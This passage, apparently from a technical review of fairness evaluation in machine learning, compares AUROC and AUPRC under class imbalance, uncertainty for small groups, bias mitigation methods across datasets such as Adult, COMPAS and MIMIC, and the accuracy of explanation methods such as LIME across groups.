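| Accuracy | 90% | 91% | 71% |
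| Precision | None flagged | 63% | 23% |
| AUPRC | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 64% | 75% |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, averages a model's precision over all levels of recall. As the cut-off falls, a model finds more of the positive cases but usually loses precision. The cautious model scores better on accuracy, precision and AUPRC, while the broad model scores better on balanced accuracy and AUROC. The broad model is less accurate than flagging nobody.

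Which model is better depends on what the hospital does when a patient is flagged. The cautious model is more useful if staff have time to review only 50 patients, and the broad model is more useful if the response is a cheap extra check. Balanced accuracy involves a value judgment because it gives the 100 deaths the same total weight as the 900 survivors, so correctly flagging one more patient who dies counts as much as avoiding nine false alarms. In the law-school data, correctly predicting one more failure would count as much as avoiding about 19 false alarms.

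Such disagreements also occur in practice. *Evaluating link prediction* (2025) compared methods for predicting missing connections in networks, and on many of its imbalanced test sets the methods ranked quite differently by AUROC than by AUPRC. *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values* tested ten popular tools and found that the ranking of classifiers by AUPRC also differed between tools.

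AUPRC is also hard to compare between groups with different base rates. *CODE-II* (2025), which presents a dataset of heart recordings, explains that a random model's AUPRC equals the base rate. An AUPRC of 0.60 is therefore 12 times the chance level for a condition that 5 percent of people have, but only 1.2 times the chance level for one that half of them have. If the positive label is passing the bar, a random model would have an AUPRC of about 0.97 for white students and 0.78 for Black students, a 19-point gap due entirely to the groups' different pass rates.

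### The dispute over precision-recall area

Many researchers believe that AUPRC is better than AUROC when positive cases are rare. McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found this claim in 424 of them. Of these, 167 cited nothing for it, and another 135 cited only papers that don't contain it.

Their argument against the claim starts by writing the two measures in the same form. If p is the base rate, then

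AUROC = 1 − average of FPR

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − p) × average of (FPR ÷ share flagged)

To calculate the averages, we set the cut-off at the score of each positive case in turn. The only difference that depends on the model is that AUPRC divides by the share of cases flagged. This share is small near the top of the ranking, so a false positive there lowers AUPRC more than one further down.

Suppose four of ten patients die. If the patient ranked first survives and the one ranked second dies, swapping them raises the precision at that death from 1/2 to 1. AUPRC averages precision over the four deaths, so it rises by 0.125. If the patient ranked ninth survives and the one ranked tenth dies, swapping them raises the precision at that death from 4/10 to 4/9, and AUPRC rises by only 0.011. AUROC rises by 1/24, or about 0.042, in both cases.

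This matters for fairness because a group with a low base rate has few people near the top of the score ranking. McDermott and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated for such a group and its base rate shrinks towards zero, the correction that raises AUPRC most will almost certainly involve only people from the other group. A team that chooses between models by AUPRC may therefore neglect the group with fewer positive cases.

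They first tested this on artificial data with two groups, whose base rates were 5 and 1 percent. Repeatedly choosing the changes that most improved AUPRC helped the higher-rate group much more. When the changes were random reshuffles of nearby scores, choosing by AUPRC also worsened the ranking in the lower-rate group. Choosing by AUROC improved both groups together. However, the reshuffling test had only 100 people per group, so the lower-rate group had about one positive case in each dataset.

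They then trained many models on Adult, COMPAS, the law-school data and MIMIC, comparing groups by sex and by race. Where the groups had similar base rates, the results were mixed. Where the rates differed more, high AUPRC was more strongly associated than high AUROC with an advantage for the higher-rate group. Across the eight combinations of dataset and attribute, the size of this effect had a rank correlation of 0.905 with the difference in base rates. The direction matches the theory, though the effect was mild and there were only eight data points.

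Van Calster and colleagues also prefer AUROC, for different reasons. They see "no grounds to call AUROC misleading" when outcomes are rare, and object that AUPRC combines how well a model ranks people with how common the outcome is. AUPRC also ignores true negatives, which matter in medicine because these are the patients spared unnecessary treatment.

Other papers still use precision-based measures. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026) concerns a heart condition with 471 negatives for each positive in its data. At that ratio, a false positive rate of 1 percent would produce nearly five false alarms per true case. The paper chooses its models by average precision, a common way to calculate AUPRC, because a screening tool flags only the highest-ranked patients. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) also argues that a low false positive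 rate can hide many false alarms.

These choices are compatible with the theorems, which show what AUPRC rewards but not whether a user should want that. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUPRC when false alarms are costly and fairness between groups is not a concern, as in choosing molecules for drug trials. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) concludes from their work that neither measure is always preferable. For comparisons between groups on these four datasets, AUROC is the safer choice. The imbalance is also much milder than 471 to 1, since MIMIC has fewer than seven survivors for each death.

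### How few people the rates depend on

Error rates are estimates, and their precision depends on the number of people with the relevant label. If a model misses a share r of n positive cases, the 95 percent confidence interval for its false negative rate is approximately

r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r) ÷ n)

If a group's test data include 40 deaths and the measured false negative rate is 40 percent, the margin of error is about 15 points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 25 to 55 percent. The gap between two groups is even less certain because both rates have errors. If each group has 40 deaths, the margin for the gap is about 21 points. To reduce the margin for a single group to five points, the test data would need to include about 370 deaths in that group.

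Papers often set aside 10 percent of the rows for testing, as Balagopalan and colleagues did. The table shows how much test data this leaves for the smaller group, based on the group sizes and base rates in McDermott and colleagues' versions of the datasets. The last column gives the margin of error for an error rate of 40 percent among the people counted.

| Dataset | Group | People in test data | With the rarer label | Margin |
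|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | White | 245 | 104 arrested again | ±9 points |
| COMPAS | Women | 122 | 48 arrested again | ±14 points |
| Adult | Black | 312 | 38 with high incomes | ±16 points |
| Adult | Women | 1,020 | 109 with high incomes | ±9 points |
| Law school | Black | 120 | 27 who fail | ±18 points |
| Law school | Women | 795 | About 36 who fail | ±16 points |
| MIMIC | Black | 202 | 19 who die | ±22 points |
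| MIMIC | Women | 782 | About 95 who die | ±10 points |

COMPAS has far fewer people than Adult or MIMIC, but its balanced labels offset much of the resulting loss of precision. On MIMIC, a difference of 20 percentage points in false negative rate between Black and white patients could easily be due to chance. Repeating the random split many times helps less than it seems to, because every split reuses the same people. This version of MIMIC has only about 187 deaths among Black patients, so even testing on all of them would leave a margin of error of seven points.

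The counts shrink further when researchers combine attributes, for example to study Black women. Balagopalan and colleagues left out such intersecting groups because they were small.

### Fairness measures as the proportions change

In *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024) studied how fairness measures behave. They listed all 553,270,671 ways that a model's right and wrong predictions could be distributed among 56 people in two groups, and calculated six fairness gaps for each, including the gaps in accuracy, true positive rate and precision.

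The gaps in accuracy and in the share predicted positive kept a wide range of possible values at every class ratio, but the gap in true positive rate did not. If each group has one positive case, the model either finds it or misses it, so the gap can only be 0 or 100 points. As positives became rarer, perfect fairness by this measure became more likely to occur by chance. If a group has no positives, the gap is undefined.

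Researchers tested how the share of people with high incomes affects gaps between men and women in model performance, using samples of 1,100 people from Adult. Each sample had equal numbers of men and women, and the same share of each had high incomes. The researchers varied that share from 1 to 99 percent and trained six kinds of model on 50 random splits. The gap in true positive rate became unstable when few people had high incomes, and the gap in false positive rate became unstable when few had low incomes. Gaps in predictive value were even less stable. Changing the share of women had much less effect.

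A third of each sample was used for testing, so at 1 percent there were only about four people with high incomes to compare. Ordinary sampling error probably explains much of the instability. The larger study has a different weakness in that it treats every set of predictions as equally likely, including ones worse than guessing. Brzezinski and colleagues defend this as requiring the fewest assumptions and acknowledge that using 56 people may overstate how often perfect fairness occurs.

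Their results are not a reason to switch to the most stable measures. The demographic parity difference is stable on the law-school data partly because it is calculated from all students, including the many who were never likely to fail. For the model that predicts that everyone will pass, the difference is always zero.

### Tests adapted to group size

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that adjusts for the size of each group. The method checks whether chance could explain a gap between groups, rather than whether the gap exceeds a fixed limit. The paper includes experiments on Adult and COMPAS, and Ferrara's thesis of June 2026 also includes the method.

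The method compares the share of a group predicted positive with the share among everyone else. It first counts the positive and negative predictions inside and outside the group. If all four counts are at least 30, it calculates an ordinary confidence interval with this standard error, where r is a share predicted positive, n a number of people, and the subscripts mark the group and everyone else:

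√(r₁(1 − r₁) ÷ n₁ + r₂(1 − r₂) ÷ n₂)

If any count is below 30, the method switches to a Bayesian calculation. It adds one imaginary person to each count, draws many sets of true rates plausible given the totals, and uses the middle 95 percent of the resulting gaps as the interval. In either case, it reports a violation if the interval excludes zero.

The difference matters most for tiny groups. The intervals below, in percentage points, are for gaps in the share of people in the Adult dataset who are predicted to have a high income.

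| Group | People | Ordinary interval | Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls under 18 of "other" race | 2 | −20 to −19 | −19 to +49 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander men over 65 | 12 | −27 to +4 | −18 to +18 |
| White women over 65 | 210 | −18 to −12 | −17 to −12 |
| Black people | 1,522 | −13 to −10 | −13 to −10 |

The ordinary interval for the two girls is far too narrow. The model evidently predicted a low income for both, and the formula assigns no uncertainty to a rate of exactly zero. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing the test rows, gave the same interval.

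Ferrara and colleagues trained boosted trees on 20 random splits of each dataset and audited every combination of race, age and sex. A fixed limit of ten points produced false alarms in small groups. It flagged a violation for one small COMPAS group in about half the splits, while the new test gave the same result in all of them. The limit also missed a gap of less than ten points in a large Adult group, although the gap was too consistent to be chance.

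Some groups are too small to test at all. If a model gives 90 percent of people an unfavourable prediction, a group needs at least 35 members, all with unfavourable predictions, before the test can detect a disadvantage. The chance of 35 such predictions in a row is 0.9³⁵, or about 2.5 percent, which is the limit for each tail of a two-sided 5 percent test. Similarly, if a model flags 5 percent of patients, as the MIMIC benchmark model did, a group of 71 with no flags would be too small to show that the model flags it less often.

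A result of "no violation" in a small group doesn't mean the model is fair to that group. In a very large group, the test can find violations too small to matter, so readers also need the size of the gap. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. Adult has nearly 90 groups defined by one, two or three attributes, and the procedure tests each one separately, so a perfectly fair model would fail for about four of them at the 5 percent level. The paper mainly tests demographic parity. Its intervals for the gap in true positive rate are wider because they use only people with a positive label.

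### Resampling and reweighting

Researchers often respond to rare outcomes by changing the training data. They can discard some of the common cases (undersampling), copy the rare ones (oversampling), or give the rare ones more weight. Undersampling half of the law-school data until passes and fails are equally common would reduce it from about 10,000 students to about 1,000. Oversampling keeps every student but adds no new information about those who failed.

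All three methods change the base rate that the model learns. If 5 percent of students fail but the training data makes the rate look like 50 percent, the model will overestimate each student's odds of failing by a factor of about 19. A student with a true risk of 5 percent gets a prediction of 50 percent, and one with a risk of 10 percent gets 68 percent. The ranking may hardly change, but the model is no longer calibrated. Dividing the predicted odds by 19 corrects this.

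Balancing the labels and keeping a cut-off of 50 percent therefore has much the same effect as lowering the cut-off to 5 percent on the original data. Balancing makes the model more useful but can also widen the measured gap. A model that predicts everyone will pass has no parity difference, while Balagopalan and colleagues' balanced logistic regression had a difference of 25.9 points.

By Wightman's figures, balancing the labels separately within each race would multiply the odds of failing by about 29 for white students and 3.5 for Black students. If the model can infer race, a true risk of 10 percent becomes a prediction of 77 percent for a white student and 28 percent for a Black student. This can narrow the gap in warnings, but it does so by holding the two groups to different standards.

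Balancing the groups instead, so that each has the same number of training examples, does not change their base rates. It can help if the model was fitting the smaller group poorly. When Balagopalan and colleagues balanced or reweighted groups while training explanations of their models, the gaps between groups in the explanations' accuracy shrank but did not disappear, and the benefit depended on the dataset.

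Another option is to generate artificial cases. *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (2026) proves that this can raise AUPRC under severe imbalance, but the guarantee weakens as the imbalance grows and covers overall performance, not gaps between groups. *Bias Begins with Data* reports that rebalancing sometimes makes the labels collapse, which leaves LFR, one of the methods Ding and colleagues tried on Adult, unusable.

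Test data should keep its original proportions. Balanced test sets made some methods look fairer in Li and colleagues' comparison, and they also inflate precision. The invented hospital's broad model, for example, would rise from 23 to 73 percent precision on a test set with 100 deaths and only 100 survivors.

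## Whether results for bias mitigation methods hold across datasets

Researchers usually test a new bias mitigation method on a few datasets, often including Adult or COMPAS, and report that it narrows a gap between groups. Several large experiments since 2023 have tested whether such results hold on other datasets.

The invented bank with 200 borrowers can illustrate how bias mitigation methods act on the data, the training and the predictions. Of the 100 borrowers in group A, 40 defaulted, as did 20 of the 100 in group B.

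### Acting on the data

Reweighing leaves every row unchanged but makes some rows count more than others in training, so that group and label are no longer related. For each combination of group and label, it works out how many people there would be if the two were unrelated, and divides that by the actual number:

weight = (people in group × people with label ÷ everyone) ÷ people with both

Across the whole bank, 60 of 200 people defaulted. If default had nothing to do with group, each group would have 30 defaulters.

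| Group | Label | Actual number | Number if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Defaulted | 40 | 30 | 0.75 |
| A | Repaid | 60 | 70 | 1.17 |
| B | Defaulted | 20 | 30 | 1.50 |
| B | Repaid | 80 | 70 | 0.88 |

With these weights, both groups have a default rate of 30 percent. A model trained with them is less likely to use membership of group A, or features correlated with it, to predict default. But it also learns a rate that is too low for A and too high for B. Its predictions can still differ between the groups because nothing forces them to be equal.

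### Acting on the training

Adversarial debiasing trains two models against each other. The first predicts the label, and the second, called the adversary, predicts the sensitive attribute from the first model's output or internal calculations. The first model is trained to predict the label accurately while making the adversary's predictions less accurate.

Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026), in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, do this inside a single neural network. Training a network means repeatedly adjusting its internal weights in whatever direction reduces its error. Here, the part of the network that both predictions share follows a modified rule:

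benefit of an adjustment = reduction in label error − λ × reduction in the adversary's error

Suppose the bank's network uses postcodes, which partly reveal a borrower's group. Relying slightly more on the postcode would reduce the label error by 2 units and the adversary's error by 5. If λ is 0.1, the net benefit is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the network relies more on the postcode. If λ is 1, the net benefit is 2 − 5 = −3, so it relies less on the postcode. A larger λ therefore hides the group better but reduces accuracy more.

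Other methods of this kind let the user set a limit on the gap. Exponentiated gradient, which Agarwal and colleagues developed and Ding and colleagues tried on the reconstructed Adult data, retrains an ordinary model many times, each time changing how much each error counts to push the gap towards the limit. The final classifier chooses at random among the resulting models.

### Acting on the predictions

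Setting group-specific thresholds means using a different cut-off for each group without changing the trained model. The bank's model flags 75 percent of defaulters in group A and wrongly flags 20 percent of those who repaid. In group B, it flags 60 percent of defaulters and 10 percent of those who repaid. Suppose that lowering the cut-off for B flags three more of its 20 defaulters and eight more of the 80 people who repaid. Both rates now match those in A, so the equalized odds difference falls from 15 percentage points to zero, but accuracy in B falls from 84 to 79 percent.

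Each cut-off gives a group one pair of rates, the share of defaulters found and the share of other borrowers wrongly flagged. Two groups may have no suitable pair in common, in which case the method can choose between two cut-offs at random for each borrower. If one cut-off gives rates of 60 and 10 percent and another gives 80 and 30 percent, a coin toss between them gives 70 and 20 percent on average. Matching the groups' rates may mean making worse predictions for the group that the model predicts better.

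Allowing a small gap reduces the need for coin tosses. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, provide software that finds the most accurate set of cut-offs for any gap the user accepts. In the example they plot, allowing a gap of five points removes the need for coin tosses.

This method requires each person's group when making a decision, whereas reweighing and adversarial debiasing use the sensitive attribute only in training. It also gives different decisions to people with the same predicted risk, which Corbett-Davies and Goel object to.

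### The same methods on Adult and COMPAS

Li and colleagues ran eight established methods on Adult, COMPAS and their credit-card data before comparing them with language models. The table shows some of their results for sex. The gaps are in percentage points, averaged over four types of model and three random splits. "Parity gap" means the demographic parity difference, and "TPR gap" means the difference in true positive rate.

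| Method | Acts on | Adult, parity gap | Adult, TPR gap | COMPAS, parity gap | COMPAS, TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | – | 18.1 | 9.6 | 28.4 | 22.1 |
| Correlation tuning | Data | 13.3 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| FairMask | Data | 17.6 | 8.4 | 14.2 | 9.7 |
| Adversarial debiasing | Training | 4.8 | 21.8 | 34.8 | 26.9 |
| Equalized odds post-processing | Predictions | 10.5 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
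| Reject option | Predictions | 3.6 | 15.7 | 5.7 | 4.2 |

Correlation tuning edits the training data to make sex and label less correlated, and FairMask adjusts the recorded sex. The reject option method changes predictions close to the cut-off.

Adversarial debiasing removed nearly three quarters of the parity gap on Adult but widened the gap on COMPAS. FairMask barely reduced the gap on Adult but halved it on COMPAS. Testing both methods on only one of these datasets would therefore give a misleading picture of how they perform on the other. Results also depend on the sensitive attribute. Although adversarial debiasing widened the COMPAS gap for one attribute, it halved the gap between racial groups, from 28.7 to 13.7 points.

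On Adult, the two methods that most reduced the demographic parity gap widened the true positive rate (TPR) gap. We should expect some conflict between the two measures on this dataset because high incomes are almost three times as common among men as among women. On COMPAS, every method in the table that narrowed either gap narrowed both.

Five of the eight methods, including correlation tuning, FairMask and equalized odds post-processing, reduced the average odds difference in all six combinations of dataset and attribute, but the size of the improvement varied. Equalized odds post-processing removed 61 percent of the gap in true positive rate between the sexes on Adult, lowering accuracy by 2.3 points, and 89 percent on COMPAS, lowering accuracy by 3.7 points.

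### Seven methods on 44 datasets

Three datasets are too few to show what makes a method succeed or fail. In October 2025, *Bias Begins with Data* introduced FairGround, a collection of 44 datasets with software that prepares them all in the same way. The collection is less varied than 44 separate sources would be, because it includes three versions of COMPAS, two of the law-school data, four of German Credit and ten files from folktables. It doesn't include MIMIC.

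The team tested 136 combinations of datasets and sensitive attributes. If a dataset had fewer than four sensitive attributes, they tested each one alone and every pair, such as sex and age together. Otherwise, they tested each attribute only alone. The software made every label binary and merged groups until two remained, because some of the methods can't handle more.

The experiment compared seven methods:

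| Method | Acts on | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Learning Fair Representations (LFR) | Data | Re-encodes rows so that they reveal less about the group |
| Disparate Impact Remover | Data | Edits feature values to make their distributions more alike between groups |
| Adversarial Debiasing | Training | Trains the model against an adversary that guesses the group |
| Meta-Algorithm | Training | Finds an accurate classifier that meets a chosen fairness constraint |
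| GerryFair | Training | Repeatedly finds and corrects the worst-treated subgroup |
| Grid Search Reduction | Training | Trains many models with different costs for errors and keeps the best |
| Group-specific thresholds | Predictions | Sets a separate cut-off for each group |

The baseline was a logistic regression without mitigation. The methods that act on data or predictions also used logistic regression as their model. Each method and the baseline ran five times on every combination, with a different random seed and train-test split each time, for a total of 136 × 8 × 5 = 5,440 models.

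The paper's text describes the last method as using group-specific thresholds, but one of its tables lists "CalibratedEqOdds", a different technique in AI Fairness 360. The results for this method may therefore be weak evidence about thresholds.

The team subtracted the baseline's score from each model's score on balanced accuracy, F1, demographic parity difference and "equalized odds difference", which here compares only true positive rates. Many of the changes were no larger than 0.01. The team counted the method as ineffective in these cases, though in some the baseline may have had no gap to remove. Where fairness improved, predictions often got worse.

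No method was consistently best. LFR, Grid Search Reduction and Adversarial Debiasing tended to rank well, but their rankings varied a lot between combinations. Adversarial Debiasing also often improved fairness at the expense of much lower accuracy.

The paper also shows how the usual datasets limit what researchers can find. Disparate Impact Remover, GerryFair and the method that acts on predictions, three of the seven methods tested, never came first on either fairness measure on Adult, COMPAS or German Credit. Each of the three did come first on at least one dataset in the full collection of 44. This doesn't prove that they are good, because a method has many more chances to come first by luck with that many datasets. But all seven methods came first on at least one measure among only five datasets, which the team chose because the methods behaved differently on them. Those five did not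 include Adult, COMPAS or the law-school data.

### What makes a dataset different

To find out which properties of a dataset matter, the team described each combination by features such as number of rows, missing values, base rates and group sizes. For each method, they trained a random forest (a model that combines the votes of many decision trees) to predict from these features how much the method would change the TPR gap.

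How well the other columns predict the sensitive attribute influenced all seven methods. The team measured this by training another random forest to guess the attribute and calculating its AUROC. The difference in base rates between groups was critical for some methods and negligible for others. Adversarial Debiasing depended less on how predictable the attribute was and more on structural details, such as the share of yes-or-no columns.

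These importance scores measure how influential a property is, but they don't show whether a method works better or worse when the sensitive attribute is easy to guess. Many of the 136 combinations also come from related files, so the random forests may partly have learned to recognise particular datasets.

The paper doesn't give this AUROC for individual datasets, so we have to infer where Adult, COMPAS and the law-school data fall. Adult is probably near the top of the range when sex is the attribute, because the values "Husband" and "Wife" reveal many people's sex. The law-school data is probably near the bottom for sex, since Kusner and colleagues found only a weak link between sex and grades or test scores. Race should be easier to predict from the law-school data because test scores differ widely by race. COMPAS is harder to place because its versions have very different columns.

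For comparison, Kenfack and colleagues found that the ordinary features in ACSIncome data from Alabama predicted a person's sex, race or age group with an average AUROC of 0.78.

### Variation within one dataset

Results can also vary between random splits of the same dataset. *Bias Begins with Data* calls standard splits critical to reproducible research, citing a 2019 comparison of mitigation methods by Friedler and colleagues. *FFB* (2023), a benchmark of methods that act during training, attributes conflicting results in earlier papers to inconsistent splits and preprocessing.

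*Through the Data Management Lens* (2021), however, found that accuracy and fairness varied little when each of its methods was run on ten random splits of Adult, with two thirds of the rows for training. The other datasets gave similar results. Adult's size favours stable results, since a third of it is still about 15,000 people. Small variations can also matter more for rankings than for scores, because a one-point change is enough to reorder methods that are within a point of each other, as most methods often were in FairGround.

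Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, examined predictions for individuals instead of averages. They trained 100 logistic regressions on random resamples of the same COMPAS training data and compared the predictions for two defendants. All 100 models predicted that the first would reoffend, but they split evenly on the second, so the prediction for that defendant depended on which model the researcher trained.

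They call the chance that two such models agree about a person "self-consistency". If B models split into B₀ that predict no and B₁ that predict yes, then

self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ ÷ (B(B − 1))

With 101 models, a 51 to 50 split scores 0.495 and a 90 to 11 split scores 0.80. The measure doesn't use the label, so the models can all agree on a wrong prediction.

With random forests on COMPAS, about half of the people in the test set had a self-consistency below 0.7, and nearly a quarter were close to 0.5, the level random guessing would give. The pattern was almost identical for both racial groups. On Adult, most people were above 0.9, but predictions were less consistent for men than for women.

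Cooper and colleagues then combined the models' predictions by vote and made no prediction for anyone with a self-consistency below 0.75, which means at least 87 of the 101 models have to agree. In the "simple" version, each vote comes from an ordinary model. In the "super" version, each vote is itself the result of a vote among many models, so the votes agree more and fewer people are left without a prediction.

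| Dataset and measure | Groups | Single models | Simple vote | Super vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, false positive gap | White, non-white | 2.1 points | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Adult, false negative gap | Men, women | 6.3 points | 4.1 | 5.8 |

From these and similar results, the paper concludes that most common benchmarks are close to fair before any mitigation. Adult is one of two exceptions. The paper attributes the larger gaps in earlier studies to their choice of a few individual models, whose error rates varied widely.

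The voting results need careful interpretation because they exclude the people on whom the system abstains, and a court or bank would still have to decide those cases. With a simple vote of random forests, almost half of the COMPAS test set would fall below the 0.75 limit. On Adult, the simple vote's error rate was 8 percent among the people it classified, but would have been close to 40 percent among those it left out.

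The false negative rates that the paper reports for single models on Adult also look too low, at 5.3 percent for women and 11.6 percent for men. The stronger model that Ding and colleagues tested missed 42 percent of white high earners. The paper's figures make more sense as shares of everyone in each group than as shares of high earners. If so, dividing them by the share of high earners in each group, 11 percent for women and 30 percent for men, gives false negative rates of about 48 percent for women and 39 percent for men. The rate is then nine or ten points higher for women, close to the 9.6-point gap that Li and colleagues found.

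The same correction raises the COMPAS gap for single models from about two points to seven or eight, which is still much smaller than the corresponding 23.6-point gap for race in Li and colleagues' results. Li and colleagues also averaged over several models and splits, so chance in picking a model can't explain the whole difference. Part of the difference may be because their models seem to have included race as a feature, while Cooper and colleagues left it out.

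The finding about individuals doesn't depend on these rates. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness*, Cooper's dissertation, also describes about a fifth of the random-forest predictions on COMPAS as arbitrary. A mitigation study that trains only one or two models on COMPAS can't show how much of an improvement came from the method and how much from retraining.

### A result that carried over

Cruz and Hardt found that, on every dataset they tried, no other method they tested beat taking the most accurate model available and giving each group its own cut-off. Hundreds of papers since 2016 had claimed to improve on that approach.

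"Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness" argues that earlier comparisons between group-specific cut-offs and other bias mitigation methods made two mistakes. Researchers applied the cut-offs to one model and compared the result with a method built on a better model. They also used the cut-offs to remove the gap in error rates between groups completely, but let the other method leave some of it. Removing only part of the gap reduces accuracy less.

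Their solution to the first problem is called "unprocessing". Suppose a mitigated model has 80 percent accuracy and a gap of 3 points, while an ordinary model has 82 percent accuracy and a gap of 20 points. Neither is better on both measures. Unprocessing takes the mitigated model's risk scores and finds the most accurate cut-offs for them, ignoring fairness. If the result is 81 percent accurate, the ordinary model's scores are better. The researcher can then adjust the ordinary model's cut-offs until its gap is also 3 points, and compare the two models' accuracy at the same gap.

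The main experiment used the five folktables tasks with four racial groups. Cruz and Hardt combined four kinds of ordinary model with five mitigation methods, including LFR and exponentiated gradient, to get 20 variants. They trained each variant 50 times with different settings, for 1,000 models per task. They used one part of the data to choose the most accurate model after unprocessing, and another to test its cut-offs against all 1,000 models. They repeated the experiment with only white and Black people, and on a survey of medical spending, training about 11,000 models in all.

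In every case, the adjusted cut-offs matched or beat all other models at every size of gap, within the margin of error. The best scores always came from boosted trees, but on three of the five tasks a mitigation method had already been applied to those trees, so such methods can help by producing better scores. Exponentiated gradient took about ten times as long to train as ordinary boosted trees.

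There is a theoretical reason to expect this result to hold on other datasets. If a model's risk scores are close to the best possible, group-specific cut-offs are close to the best way of equalising error rates. Boosted trees can probably produce such scores with hundreds of thousands of rows and a few dozen columns at most. They may not with a few thousand defendants or law students, and the study included neither. Cruz and Hardt left out COMPAS because of its measurement problems and used ACSIncome instead of the original Adult. They tested only equalized odds, so the result doesn't cover demographic parity or show that equal error rates are a good goal.

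Ding and colleagues found that the method reduced accuracy by different amounts in different states, so the loss measured in one state can't be assumed to hold in another.

The study may also explain some of the instability in FairGround, where the methods that act on data or predictions used logistic regression, while some others came with their own models, such as the neural network in Adversarial Debiasing. A method's rank may therefore change because of how well its model suits the dataset rather than how well it mitigates bias.

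Angelozzi and Arcolezi provide some support from a different setting, in which they used artificial training data based on Adult, COMPAS, ACSIncome data from Utah and a simulated dataset. They found reweighing, the reject option method and equalized odds post-processing the most reliable. Reweighing often reduced accuracy, while the other two methods, which adjust predictions, tended to offer the best balance between fairness and accuracy.

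### Models trained for fairness in advance

Tabular foundation models are neural networks trained in advance on huge numbers of tables. A user gives the model some labelled rows, and it predicts the labels of new rows without further training. Users therefore can't apply bias mitigation methods that work during training, such as adversarial debiasing.

Kenfack and colleagues build fairness into the model's original training. They trained their model, FairTFM, on 300,000 artificial tables. In each table, a randomly chosen column served as the sensitive attribute, and the model learned to predict the label while keeping an adversary from inferring that column. For a real task, the user marks the sensitive attribute in the labelled rows, but the rows to be predicted don't need to include it.

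They tested the model on 120 census tasks, one for each combination of the five folktables labels, three attributes and eight states. They added 12 tasks from other datasets: three from Adult, one from COMPAS, two from the law-school data, and the rest from German Credit, hospital records of diabetes patients and photographs of celebrities. TabPFN-2.5 is a leading foundation model with no fairness training, and XGBoost is a widely used boosted-tree method.

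| Model | Census: accuracy | Census: AUROC | Census: parity gap | Other 12: accuracy | Other 12: AUROC | Other 12: parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-2.5 | 77.0% | 0.80 | 12.1 | 79.3% | 0.83 | 9.7 |
| XGBoost | 74.4% | 0.76 | 11.6 | 78.0% | 0.80 | 10.0 |
| FairTFM, λ = 0.7 | 72.9% | 0.75 | 7.7 | 75.2% | 0.80 | 4.9 |
| FairTFM, λ = 25 | 68.8% | 0.73 | 5.9 | 70.8% | 0.74 | 1.1 |

The average result held on the other tasks as well as the census tasks. This is good evidence that the approach doesn't depend on one survey, because the model was trained only on artificial tables. But the paper reports only averages for the 12 tasks, so it's unclear whether the model did well on Adult, COMPAS or the law-school data individually.

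The accuracy figures for the 12 tasks are also less impressive than they look, because a model that always predicted the more common label would be fairly accurate on Adult and the law-school data and have no parity gap. The AUROC is more reassuring, because by that measure even the version with the strongest fairness training ranks people much better than chance.

In a closer comparison on ACSIncome data from Alabama, the best method depended on the attribute. FairTFM did especially well against exponentiated gradient when the attribute was sex, but exponentiated gradient gave better trade-offs for age, on both equalized odds and true positive rates.

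### Language models against older methods

Li and colleagues compared the eight established methods with eight ways of prompting a language model, mostly GPT-4o-mini. The prompt describes a person in words and, in most versions, includes 16 labelled examples. The prompting methods try to reduce bias by choosing or relabelling those examples, for instance by taking equal numbers from each group.

Averaged over the six combinations of dataset and attribute, the parity gap was 48 percent smaller with the older methods than with the prompting methods, and accuracy was 11 percent higher. Much of the difference in fairness comes from COMPAS with race, where the average parity gap was 38.9 points for the prompting methods and 11.6 for the older ones. Without that combination, the older methods' advantage in parity gap falls to about 31 percent. On COMPAS with sex, the gaps were nearly equal, at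 13.1 and 12.7 points.

The team also tried GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking, but only on Adult. The older methods still had smaller gaps on average. Any memorisation of Adult would be more likely to help the language models than to hurt them, so it can't easily explain their larger gaps. The result may not hold for newer models or for COMPAS, where GPT-4o-mini did worst.

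Language models trained on the full dataset, rather than shown 16 examples, came much closer to the older methods. The trained models had smaller average gaps than the older methods in 61 percent of comparisons, though none of these differences was statistically significant. The effect of mitigation again depended on the dataset. After ordinary training, GPT-4o-mini had a parity gap between racial groups of 9.3 points on Adult and 43.2 on COMPAS. Applying correlation tuning to the data before training left the Adult gap at 9.3 points but cut the COMPAS gap to 11.7.

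## Whether explanations are equally accurate for each group

Neural networks and boosted trees are too complicated for most users to follow, so a judge or doctor who gets a prediction from one may want an explanation. Post hoc explanation methods fit a simpler model to the predictions of the finished model, called the black-box model. The simpler model rarely matches the black-box model perfectly. If it matches better for men than for women, the explanations for women are less reliable, even if the black-box model treats the sexes alike.

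In 2022, Balagopalan and colleagues tested whether four explanation methods were equally accurate for each group in COMPAS, Adult, the law-school data and MIMIC. Theirs appears to be the only study that runs the same test on all four datasets.

### How the four methods work

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, explains one prediction at a time. For a table of people, it works like this:

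1. Create many imaginary people by adding random noise to the features of the real person. Balagopalan and colleagues used 5,000 for each real one.
2. Run the black-box model on all of them.
3. Give each imaginary person a weight that shrinks with their distance from the real person. Ribeiro and colleagues use exp(−distance² ÷ width²), where the width sets how large the neighbourhood is.
4. Choose a limited number of features, so that the result is short enough to read.
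5. Fit a weighted sum of those features to the model's predictions, so that close neighbours count most.
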